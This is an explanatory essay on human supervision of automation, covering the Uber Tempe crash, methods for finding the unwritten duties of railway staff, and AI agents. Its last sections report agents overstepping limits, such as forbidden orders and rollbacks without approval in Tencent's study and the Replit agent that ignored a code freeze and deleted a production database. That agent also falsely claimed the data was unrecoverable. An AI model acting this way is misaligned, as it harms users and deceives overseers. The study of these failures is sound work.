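The crash is imperfect evidence for Bainbridge's argument. Nothing suggests that the driver had lost her skill at the wheel, and she was streaming a programme, which is different from losing concentration after half an hour of trying to watch the road. The NTSB nevertheless called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less well because it seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds continuously. Someone steering by hand could hardly do that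 without leaving the lane. Manual driving had required a minimum of attention, and Uber did little to replace that requirement.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second employee back in the car and installed a camera system that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. It also changed its radar frequency, which resolved the conflict that had led it to switch off Volvo's emergency braking, so the braking could stay on.

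### Watching from a distance

The safety driver in Tempe could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen, but a supervisor in a control centre depends on what the vehicle transmits. The driver at Lamington felt the dip and the tanker driver at Buncefield smelled petrol, and a camera would have transmitted neither cue. Engineers can add microphones, vibration sensors and gas detectors, but they have to anticipate which cues will matter, whereas a person on the spot already has all the senses.

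The supervisor's workload also depends on the number of vehicles. If each of *n* vehicles asks for help *r* times an hour and each request takes *m* minutes, the fleet needs *n* × *r* × *m* minutes of a supervisor's time an hour. In an invented fleet of 20 cars that each ask once every two hours, with three minutes per request, one supervisor is busy for 30 minutes an hour. If a power cut then makes every car ask once every ten minutes, the work rises to 360 minutes an hour, enough for six people. Requests surged like this when San Francisco's traffic lights failed, and such a surge can't be predicted from the average workload.

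The same supervisor could not keep watch over the fleet even on a quiet day. With twenty cars, the supervisor could watch each one for only three minutes an hour and would have no time left to answer requests. In practice, remote staff respond when a vehicle requests help, so they are unlikely to catch mistakes that the vehicle fails to detect.

They also start each request without the running knowledge that Bainbridge describes. The remote agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was judging the scene from another state. A driver on that street might have watched the bus pull up and the children gather.

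Remote supervision is more promising where the vehicle can stop and wait safely, because the supervisor then has time to find out what is happening. The choice of stopping place matters because a train is much safer waiting at a platform than in a smoke-filled tunnel.

### Who takes the blame

The Tempe safety driver was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program and that Uber shared the blame. Prosecutors had declined to charge the company.

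*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the case as one example of a wider pattern. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an accident in a system they had limited control over, and so protects the technology's reputation.

Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators' actions made it worse, but other people had designed the control room and put off repairing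 a pipe that had given trouble for weeks.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the story became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mostly in the first days after a highly publicised accident.

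The Tempe driver only partly fits the idea. She could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, which makes her more responsible than someone misled by a faulty display. But she had no say in the decisions to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking and remove the second operator from the car, and she was the only person prosecuted.

Blaming the supervisor can also hide the duty the designers left to her. If a company records such a crash as human error and replaces her, it may never ask why its software needed her to look out for pedestrians. The crash then counts toward the share of accidents attributed to human error, which people cite as a reason for more automation.

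### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to the people who supervise such agents, and summarise their claim as "oversight degrades the overseer".

An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than its user can properly review them. Users are usually trying to get their own work done as well, so they look for shortcuts. In one study cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced programmers trusted that an agent would follow its plan, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Users also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop as well. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users may teach the agents to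 write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and its evidence varies in strength. The programmers' shortcuts bear directly on supervision. A brain-recording study that found weaker connectivity in people writing essays with a language model relates to it much less directly. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. A direct test would follow the same supervisors for months and measure how many of an agent's errors they caught with and without regular practice at doing the work themselves.

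One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its plan is harder to follow as it unfolds. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Supervisors of software also have an advantage over a remote train controller, because a complete log can preserve every action for later review. The log helps only if the harm can still be undone and the reviewer checks the log itself, since the agent's summary may be wrong.

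Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about AI safety in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They think many current approaches make operators and users responsible for noticing and controlling risk, when designers could often remove the hazard.

### When supervision works

Human supervision of automation can work. Elish accepts that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer, and those aircraft had pilots on board. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another experiment, pilots reported planning more when an autopilot flew the aircraft during an emergency, apparently because it freed them to think.

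Between them, Bainbridge and Mitchell and colleagues name conditions that make a supervisor more likely to succeed:

- The supervisor has time to understand the problem. If a failure leaves only seconds and gives no earlier warning, the machine has to respond by itself. Bainbridge would not build a plant that can't do this if the cost of failure is unacceptable.
- The system shuts itself down wherever that is simple and cheap.
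- Failures are obvious, with alarms for rare events and, if necessary, alarms on the alarms.
- The machine makes decisions by a method and at a speed that the supervisor can follow, if the supervisor has to check them in detail.
- Supervisors regularly do the work themselves, for example by taking the controls for a short period each shift or practising on a simulator.
- They take breaks and rotate between tasks.
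- They have the expertise to judge the output, do not benefit from approving it, and have no productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

Uber's arrangement failed the first and third of these conditions by design. Once the software recognised the emergency, the driver had about a second to respond, and the alarm sounded only when that second was nearly over.

Meeting the conditions costs money. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene. A company that automated to save on staff may be reluctant to pay for that training.

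Another option is to keep the person doing part of the work. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate whether driver and machine should share control or trade it. Sharing keeps the driver's hands and attention on the task, so it should preserve more of the duties that depend on driving, but it gives up the freedom many buyers want from automation.

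A company can test whether its supervisors still notice trouble by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. A supervisor who catches all of 30 independent planted errors probably misses fewer than one in ten of that kind, because someone who missed one in ten would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time. That result would give some basis for the figure of 0.1 that analysts of fuel depots often assumed without evidence. Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting the system if the rate of computer failures is artificially raised, so the company has to plant errors sparingly and may need months to reach 30. The test is also limited to the kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

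## Finding the duties before the people leave

Planted errors can show whether a supervisor still notices known kinds of trouble, but somebody first has to find out what operators notice and do. The best time is while they are still doing the job, because afterwards their memories fade and nobody can watch them work.

Starting a train at a crowded platform is a good task for comparing the methods, because it looks simple and mistakes can kill. RAIB's *Summary of Learning 03* (2024) warns that door controls do not always detect thin objects, so a train can drag whatever is caught in its doors along the platform. Crowds also make it hard for staff to see every door.

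*Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation* (Suzuki, 2025) describes how this might work on the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka, where semi-automatic trains are planned from about 2028. An attendant watches passengers board, then presses a switch that closes the platform doors and signals the driver to close the train doors. The attendant checks that nobody is caught in a door or standing between the train and the platform doors, then gives permission to depart. The driver checks the signal and the door light, releases the brakes and presses a button, and the train drives itself out of the station. Suppose the railway later wanted to replace the attendant with cameras and software.

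### Breaking the job into steps

Hierarchical task analysis, which British psychologists developed in the 1960s, describes a job as a tree of goals. The analyst states the overall goal, divides it into sub-goals, and divides those again until more detail would add little. Each group of sub-goals gets a plan, which says in what order and under what conditions the operator carries them out. For the platform attendant, the tree might look like this:

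- 0 Start the train safely. Plan: do 1 to 4 in order. If a passenger is caught in a door, have the doors reopened and return to 2.
- 1 Check that the signal permits departure.
- 2 Close the doors.
  - 2.1 Check that passengers have finished getting on and off.
  - 2.2 Order the doors to close.
- 3 Check the train.
  - 3.1 Check that nobody is between the train and the platform doors.
  - 3.2 Check that nobody is caught in a train door.
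  - 3.3 Check that both sets of doors have closed.
- 4 Let the train go.
  - 4.1 Give the driver permission.
  - 4.2 Press the emergency stop if somebody turns out to be in the gap.

The analyst can then ask what information each step needs. Step 3.1, for instance, requires a view of the whole gap, so the software would need cameras or sensors along the full length of the train.

Most of the attendant's skill is in step 2.1, but the word "check" in the tree doesn't convey it. Boarding never quite finishes at a crowded platform, so the attendant has to judge when a break in the flow of passengers is long enough. A designer who takes the step literally might specify a sensor that waits for an empty doorway, which could delay the train for a long time.

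Analysts also tend to leave out variations in how people do the work. In *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, five consultant surgeons refined a task analysis of a hand operation until it described a single best method. That suits a study of surgical errors, but someone looking for hidden duties needs the variations that such a panel removes.

The tree also depends on whose job the analyst describes. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* reports a task analysis of an operation in which surgeons inject cement into a damaged vertebra. The analysis lists 21 sub-steps for surgeons, 20 for nurses and 22 for anaesthetists. Surgeons and nurses shared 18, but anaesthetists shared only five with either group, so an analyst who asked only the surgeons would have missed most of the anaesthetists' work. At the platform,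 the driver and control room staff may know of duties that the attendant would not mention.

Things that people sense while doing another task are hard to place in a task tree. In *Who is Responsible for What*, Saager, Kruse and Naumann (2024) drew up a task tree for remote control of driverless trains, based on published work and some assumptions, and then interviewed two experts. One, a former train driver, said that remote operators would still need a driver's main sensory impressions, including the view to the sides and the condition of the rails.

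### Going back over a real incident

Cognitive task analysis looks for the knowledge and decisions behind the visible steps. Analysts may watch people work, ask them to think aloud, or prompt their memory with questions, according to *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*. One of the best-known techniques is the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s while studying firefighters. The interviewer goes over one incident several times:

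1. Ask the operator for a real incident in which their own judgement made a difference.
2. Draw up a timeline and correct it with the operator.
3. At each decision, ask what the operator noticed, expected and wanted to achieve, and what else they considered.
4. Ask what would have happened if a cue had been missing, or if a beginner had been in charge.

In an invented example, an attendant remembers holding a train one evening although the monitors looked clear. Going through the timeline, she recalls that a man in the doorway kept looking back at the platform. She had seen him earlier with a small child, who was now in the gap and too short to show up on the cameras. The task tree has no step for watching parents' faces, and when asked about beginners, she says a trainee would have let the train go.

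Cues like this may mean little on their own. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (1995) describes how nurses in neonatal intensive care recognise early NEC, a dangerous bowel disease. Each early sign is likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay even without NEC, so experienced nurses follow small changes over time and look for clusters. The teaching literature gave new nurses little help with this. A monitor with a separate alarm for each sign would probably either sound constantly or miss the pattern.

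Analysts have also used the method before a machine was introduced. Baxter's *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems* describes its use on a neonatal ward that was due to receive FLORENCE, software that helps staff choose ventilator settings. The analysts wanted to learn which features of the ward's work would affect the software's success. Militello's *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026) describes a simplified set of interviews for people who have not studied psychology, so a railway might not need to hire specialists.

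### How much experts leave out

People can leave out much of a job when they explain it in the ordinary way. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a study of three experts who taught an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. Researchers filmed the lessons and compared them with a list of 46 steps. On average, the experts left out 71% of the knowledge steps, 51% of the action steps and 73% of the decision steps. In interviews afterwards, the experts described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% after prompting.

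The sample was small, with three people teaching one short procedure and only five decision steps on the list. The teachers may have deliberately omitted some steps because they thought the students already knew them. But the researchers built the list from interviews with three other surgeons, so it could not include a step that all of those surgeons had left out. The true share of omissions could therefore be higher than the study found.

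Interviewing more experts should help, though less than it would if their omissions were independent. In that case, if each expert left out a third of the steps even after prompting, three experts together would miss only about 4% (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3). But some steps are probably hard for everyone to put into words, so they will be missing from every interview.

The steps recovered in interviews can at least be taught. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and trainee surgeons to two versions of a course on an airway procedure. The 12 whose course drew on expert interviews scored 17.75 out of 19 on a practical test, against 15.14 for the 14 who took the usual course. However, the researchers had derived the marking checklist from the same interviews, and the interview-based group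 had practised with an aid based on that checklist. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test. The result is therefore weak evidence that the missing steps matter to patients.

The critical decision method is likely to miss duties that never produce a memorable incident. An attendant who moves people back from the platform edge 50 times a shift may not think of it when an interviewer asks for a difficult case.

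### Starting from the hazard

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the harm to be prevented instead of the operator's account of the job. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives four steps: define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen.

A control action is a command, such as pressing a switch. The model also shows the feedback that tells each person or machine what is happening. For each command, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe:

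| Way of being unsafe | Example at the platform |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The attendant does not press the emergency stop when somebody is in the gap. |
| Given when it is dangerous | The attendant permits departure while a passenger is caught in a door. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The driver closes the doors while people are still boarding. |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The driver stops reopening the doors before a trapped passenger is free. |

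The next step is to look for causes. The attendant may have had the right information and acted wrongly, or the information may have been missing or false. The command may never have arrived, or it may have arrived and the equipment did not respond.

Suzuki examined 20 control actions and found 59 ways they could be unsafe. In one scenario, a thin bag strap is caught in a door that registers as closed, so both the attendant and the driver believe the train can leave. In another, a sensor correctly detects a short child in the gap, but the attendant ignores the alert. Attendants can usually see whoever has set off the sensor, so they have learned to trust their eyes over it. Suzuki suggests making the attendant clear the alert on a terminal before giving permission to depart.

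The best example of a hidden duty in the thesis is noticing brake wear. A driver who repeatedly has to brake harder than usual to stop in the right place will suspect that the brakes are wearing out and tell maintenance. An automatic system would brake harder and report nothing, until the train ran past the platform. An engineer who checked only whether the system stopped trains accurately would have found nothing wrong with it. Suzuki proposes that the software compare expected braking with actual braking and alert maintenance if they differ too often.

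STPA prompts an analyst to ask why braking might become insufficient, but someone still has to know that drivers report worn brakes. Suzuki may have been well placed to know this because the line's operating company supported the studies. The method also misses duties that protect against hazards nobody listed. Suzuki's six hazards include collisions, derailments and trapped passengers, but not a crush on the platform. If the attendant slows people at the foot of the stairs when the platform fills up, an analyst working from that list would not find that duty.

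An analyst can also run STPA twice, with and without the person. Yokoyama (2026), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis Applied to the Superconductive Maglev System*, did this for a planned Japanese train that has no driver, to see what a conductor with emergency controls would change. Adding the conductor removed 23 unsafe control actions and introduced 29. Most had only moved from the control room or the software to the conductor, but 11 occurred in just one of the two versions:

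- Without the conductor there were four, all about evacuation. Remote staff might, for example, open the doors while a panicking crowd was pressing against them.
- With the conductor there were seven, from causes such as the control room leaving the emergency brake to the conductor.

The four show what the conductor would contribute, so the comparison is a promising way to look for hidden duties. The totals are a poor guide to risk, because an unlikely mistake counts the same as a common one. Yokoyama also points out that odd noises and smells are hard to turn into sensor thresholds, so some of what a conductor notices might be lost even after an analyst has identified it.

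### Tracing everyday variation

The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) comes from Erik Hollnagel, who also wrote about the difference between work as imagined and work as done. It looks at how ordinary variations combine, on the view that trouble can develop without anything failing. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. List the functions that everyday work consists of, such as boarding, closing the doors and checking the gap.
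2. Describe each function by its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, what it uses up or relies on, what controls it, and how much time it has.
3. Ask how each output varies on ordinary days. It may come early or late, or be more or less exact.
4. Connect the functions wherever one depends on another's output, and follow the variations through.
5. Look for ways to monitor or dampen the combinations that could cause harm.

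Suppose a train arrives four minutes late during the evening peak. More people have gathered, so boarding takes longer, and people still coming down the stairs have time to run for the doors. Staff reopen the doors for a trapped bag, which makes the train later still. The attendant has less time to check the gap, and more people are blocking the view. All the equipment is working, and everyone is behaving much as usual.

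The analyst then asks why crowding on the platform does not become unmanageable every evening. Attendants may be sending people towards the emptier carriages before a late train arrives, or asking a colleague to watch the far end. Procedures tend to leave out such adjustments because an average day does not need them. If a designer replaced the attendants with a system that only closed the doors, these adjustments would stop.

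FRAM depends on people who know how the work varies and are willing to describe it. It does not provide a probability or a clear point at which to stop adding functions, and the diagram soon becomes hard to read. It is also poorly suited to a cue that appears once in ten years, because such a cue is not part of everyday variation.

### Comparing the methods

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from people who developed or teach them. Leveson (2003) found STPA, her own method, more complete than fault tree analysis, an older method that works backwards from an accident through combinations of failures. Suzuki and Yokoyama both wrote their theses under Thomas.

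In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared four methods at the University of Queensland: STPA, two traditional methods called HAZID and FMECA, and SAfER. HAZID is a structured group discussion of what could go wrong. In FMECA, analysts list how each component could fail and rank the failures. In SAfER, they consider the ways people might make a decision, from following the procedure to copying a colleague or guessing, and whether the design should encourage or prevent each one. On the platform, SAfER might reveal the attendants' habit of ignoring the gap sensor.

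The researchers held a one-day workshop on each of three cases: driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting, and a remotely controlled processing plant. Eight or nine people from the industry attended each one and spent about 75 minutes on each method. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were close:

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
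| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

Hassall and colleagues concluded that no method was enough alone, and suggested combining parts of several. Participants noted that HAZID relies on people who know a system's history, so it is hard to use on a new one. That is a serious weakness for a company about to automate.

The ratings are weak evidence of which method finds the most. They record participants' opinions, and no one checked the results against hazards that later proved real. The haul truck group's ratings from after its workshop are missing, every group used the methods in the same order, and no group finished its SAfER analysis. Hassall also helped develop SAfER. A stronger test would use a site that has already been automated. Analysts would apply each method using only documents and interviews from before the change. Researchers would then take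 the duties later found missing and count how many each method had identified.

### Watching the work

Watching people work can reveal duties they leave out when they describe their jobs. Hashimoto, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation and Analysis of Necessary Tasks and Responses for Unmanned Automated Bus*, observed bus drivers in Japan, starting from the moment a passenger boards, to find out what a driverless bus would have to cover. They analysed the tasks with bowtie diagrams, which put an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. They then reviewed the list with a driver and bus company staff and sorted the tasks by how certain they were about who or what would take them over.

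Several tasks involve more than driving. Somebody has to check that standing passengers are holding on before the bus moves off, and watch for vehicles passing alongside when people get off. The team thought that helping wheelchair users was difficult to automate for now. If a stone breaks a window and the system does not detect it, passengers are supposed to press the emergency button or tell the remote operator. This gives a driver's duty to untrained people, and nobody will perform it if the bus is empty.

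An observer sees what drivers do but not what they notice and decide to ignore. Drivers may also follow the rules more closely while someone is watching, and a few days of observation will probably include no emergencies.

SNCF, the French national railway, wants to compare drivers' prescribed tasks with what they actually do in a simulator. For *Preliminary Safety-Critical Scenario Analysis of Semi-Automated Train Operation*, Sun, Sango and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,647 safety events from 2015 to 2022 and attributed more than 67% of them to human error. Drivers who were shown the results said that stations were the hardest part of the job, because they have to stop precisely and open and close the doors at the right time, often in bad weather. The team prepared ten scenarios, five with manual driving and five with semi-automatic trains.

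Sun, Boy and colleagues (2024) later reported in *Function analysis for human-machine teaming for semi-automated trains* that drivers also described critical situations that included elements missing from the incident database. This supports asking operators as well as reading records. Both papers describe preparations for the simulator comparison but give no results from it, so we don't know how many hidden duties it would find.

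A simulator can only present cues its programmers put there. If it does not reproduce a dip in the track, no driver will report one, and the comparison will miss that duty. The SNCF team drew on existing training scenarios, which probably favour problems the railway already knows about.

### Records, strikes and absences

Existing records are cheaper than new studies, but each kind has its own bias. Near-miss reports include only what people thought was worth reporting and safe to admit. Staff who see corrections as part of the job, as the air traffic controllers in NASA's study did, will rarely report them.

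A log of overrides records exactly when an operator took over from a machine, but not why. It also leaves out duties that involve no controls, such as calling to a child on the platform, and it exists only where the work is already partly automated.

Phone and radio records can reveal duties that cross company boundaries. They would include the Lamington driver's call to the signaller, who worked for a different company. An analyst could sort a year of calls by what prompted them and check whether the automated system would detect each cause. But conversations in person leave no record, and staff stop reporting faults they have got used to, as the Buncefield supervisors sometimes did with their tank gauge.

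Strikes and absences provide a rough experiment, because the work continues without the usual people. If managers stand in for attendants and doors start closing on bags more often, the attendants were probably doing something the managers did not know about. A work-to-rule, in which staff do only what the rules require, can be even more informative, because it removes only the unwritten practices.

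These comparisons have several problems. Companies usually run fewer trains during a strike, stand-ins may be former attendants, and everybody may take extra care. Staff in a dispute also have a reason to make their absence noticeable. Strikes are also short, and a duty needed about once a month has only about a 10% chance of coming up during a three-day strike. An uneventful strike is therefore very weak evidence that the staff are unnecessary.

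### Trial running

A company can also run the new system while the operator stands by. At the platform, the software would close the doors and start the train, and the attendant would step in only to prevent harm. Each time the attendant intervened or wanted to, an analyst would ask why. Unlike an interview, this trial tests the actual replacement, and it can show that the software already performs a duty nobody had specified.

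The main weakness of a trial is that rare duties may not come up. If a platform attendant's judgement is needed at one departure in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 departures has a 90% chance of including no such case. The trial has to cover about 30,000 departures, or 150 days at a platform with 200 trains a day, to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Somebody must also recognise the case when it happens.

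The trial also has to cover different equipment and seasons. Network Rail's *Class 390 case study 2* describes a change to train door software that lengthened the warning and slowed the doors, which had been closing too fast for some passengers. Engineers tried it on one train, then on up to ten, before installing it on the whole fleet. Later, some doors failed to close because they no longer had enough momentum. The fleet's 2,000 doors varied and behaved differently in summer.

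A passive operator is also poor at noticing problems, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. An attendant who is still on the platform also changes the trial, because passengers may behave better when they can see a uniform. One remedy is to reverse the roles for the first part of the trial, so that the attendant does the job as usual and the software only records what it would have done. Analysts then study every case where the two differ. This keeps the attendant's cues intact, but it can't show how passengers would react to the software's decisions. A final stage with the attendant out of sight but able to stop the train would test that.

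### When to stop looking

None of these methods can show that a list of duties is complete, because a list that is missing an undiscovered duty looks the same as a complete one.

Interviewers often stop at saturation, the point where further interviews add nothing new. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* uses saturation as a guide, typically with more than 15 experts, and estimates that the work will take three to six months. At that point, more interviews of the same kind are unlikely to help, but they may still have missed duties that every interviewee finds hard to describe.

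In hierarchical task analysis, analysts traditionally stop dividing a step once the probability of doing it badly, multiplied by the severity of the consequences, is acceptably low. This rule can make them miss hidden duties, because a step may have a low failure rate only because operators are quietly correcting problems. It would be safer to estimate the probability for a beginner, or for a machine that follows the written procedure literally.

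Comparing the results of two methods gives a rough estimate of how many duties both missed. Suppose interviews find 24 duties, observation finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. Observation has found half of the duties that interviews found. If it finds half of all duties, its 18 imply a total of 36. The two lists together contain 30, so about six are still missing. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way, by marking and recapturing animals. The calculation assumes that the methods miss duties independently, but both will miss a duty that is rare and hard to describe, so six is probably too low.

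The search costs money and takes skilled staff away from their work, and a company cannot study every job for six months. It makes sense to spend most where a missed duty could kill someone and where the change would be hard to reverse. A railway that removes the attendants from one platform first can repeat the search with those who remain when something unexpected happens. If it removes them all at once, it may have to rely on what its analysts wrote down. Suzuki adds that design changes become more expensive as a project goes on, so it helps to look early. For example, software for comparing expected and actual braking would be much easier to specify before the trains are built than to add after one has overrun a platform.

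## AI agents in work that people used to do

A railway that wants to replace its platform attendants can start from a rule book, a hazard log and a regulator's guidance, but a company that hands its bookkeeping or databases to an AI agent usually has nothing comparable. Office and software work rarely had a safety case, so nearly all of its safety duties are uncredited.

The duties are ordinary ones:

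- Stopping when something looks odd. An accounts clerk sees that a supplier's bank details changed the day before a large payment, and holds the payment.
- Asking before a step that nobody can undo. An administrator rings the owner of an old database before deleting it.
- Remembering why a rule exists. A programmer knows that her team never releases software on a Friday because nobody would be there to repair it, so she also holds back a release before a public holiday.
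- Refusing an improper order. A payroll officer won't backdate a contract.
- Telling someone. A new employee mentions that the whole company can open the customer files.

Few job descriptions mention any of this, and a manager who writes instructions for an agent will probably describe only the work to be done. The argument about dropped duties therefore applies to offices too, but an agent may have learned some of these duties in training. Developers train language models on human writing that includes many accounts of careful and careless clerks, so an agent may hold the payment even if nobody told it to. Its cues are also easier to supply than a train driver's, because a changed account number is already text, unlike a dip in the track.

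Some of what office workers know is never written down. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* One interviewee said that developers pass on some project knowledge by word of mouth. A colleague can ask why somebody wrote a piece of code in a strange way, but "the model has no way to ask". Teams deal with this by writing recurring pitfalls and conventions into reusable instructions, which about 84% of the survey's respondents rated as effective. These instructions still leave out knowledge that people can't put into words.

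### Requirements that nobody states

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents meet requirements that users expect but do not mention. Each of its 205 scenarios gives an agent a simple request on a simulated iPhone, with apps and settings that it can inspect and change. In one scenario, two colleagues want to listen to a podcast on a shared pair of earbuds. To set this up properly, the agent has to switch the sound to mono, centre the audio balance, which is set far to one side, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound changes. One agent did all of this without a hint. In another scenario, the user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, but would be horrified to lose files that have no backup.

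One language model simulated the phone according to fixed rules, and another checked the agent's actions against a list of criteria. An agent passed a scenario only if it met every criterion. These are the pass rates for six of the 16 models, overall and on the 56 scenarios about irreversible harm:

| Model | All scenarios | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 48.2% |
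| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V3p1 | 27.3% | 32.1% |

Agents that failed a scenario usually still met some of its criteria. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria on average, which works out to nearly half in the scenarios it failed. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found the information it needed. Often it had not looked. For example, it changed a setting without first checking the calendar. In other cases it changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. Letting the models reason for longer added at most 1.5 percentage points.

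The scores understate how well agents would do on an ordinary sample of requests, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. At least one had also passed each scenario, so none was impossible. The agents could not ask the user questions, which is one of the duties listed above, so an agent that would have asked got no credit for it.

The models are also old by now. Newer ones are much more capable, but that doesn't guarantee a better score here, since GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5. There is some evidence of progress on destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. In coding tests where evaluators had written part of the model's output in advance, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time, against 40% to 48% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Anthropic's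 monitoring found it getting round a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. The test rates are much higher because the tests put the model in unusual situations, so a company estimating its own risk would need to know how often its work resembles those situations.

### Keeping the goal and losing the limits

On a long task, an agent accumulates more text than its model can take in at once. The software around the model then replaces the older text with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. The summary tends to record what the agent has done and what work remains, so it can easily omit an instruction to wait for somebody's approval.

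*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether AI agents stay within their permissions. The researchers, who work for the Chinese company Tencent, put five models into simulated workplaces with 16 kinds of task, such as sorting email and restoring a failed production system. Every task was legitimate, and the agent could always finish it, or stop safely, within its permissions. The researchers varied whether the task was urgent, whether a summary left out the limits on what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the system offered a forbidden action that would work. They counted a violation only if the forbidden action had a real effect in the simulation.

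The first 1,200 runs covered six of the tasks:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Summary or history keeps the limits | 0% | 9.3% |
| Summary drops the limits | 0% | 55.0% |

The zeros in the first column are unsurprising because an agent can't take an action that the system doesn't offer, so the second column is more informative. Urgency had a smaller effect than the missing limits, raising the violation rate from 49% to 61% in the worst cell.

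Ying and colleagues then ran ten new tasks that combined urgency, missing limits and a forbidden action, and 62% of 250 runs ended in a violation. The rate ranged from 30% for the most careful model to 92% for the least. When they restored only the limits, there were no violations in 250 runs. On four of the tasks, they also found no violations in 100 runs with a summary that kept the limits, against 87% with a summary that dropped them. So shortening the history does little harm if the limits are kept, although no violations in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Some agents also cross a limit they can see, as the 9.3% in the table shows.

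A new employee, like an agent, might break a rule they cannot see, but a careful one will often ask before doing something consequential. The agents showed this caution unevenly. When they could no longer see the limits, they gave somebody a privileged role in only 20% of runs and permanently purged records in 28%, which suggests that they had learned some caution about both. But they placed a binding order with a supplier in 80% of runs, and rolled back the production system without the release owner's approval in every run.

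Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the limits from the summaries, so their study does not show how often real summaries lose them. If a summary drops a limit with probability *d*, a forbidden action is then available with probability *o*, and the agent takes it with probability *v*, the rate of violations is *d* × *o* × *v*. The study measured *v*, and the other two depend on the software and the workplace. Such violations do seem to happen in practice. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which ran out of room for their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

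The Transrapid railway lost one of its manufacturer's rules in a similar way. Staff there could have remembered the older document or asked somebody who did, whereas an agent may have only the summary after compaction.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. In a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he wrote that he had been enjoying the work despite the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes" (periods when nobody may change the software), but that it had then deleted his production database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every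 proposed change before making it.

The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts.

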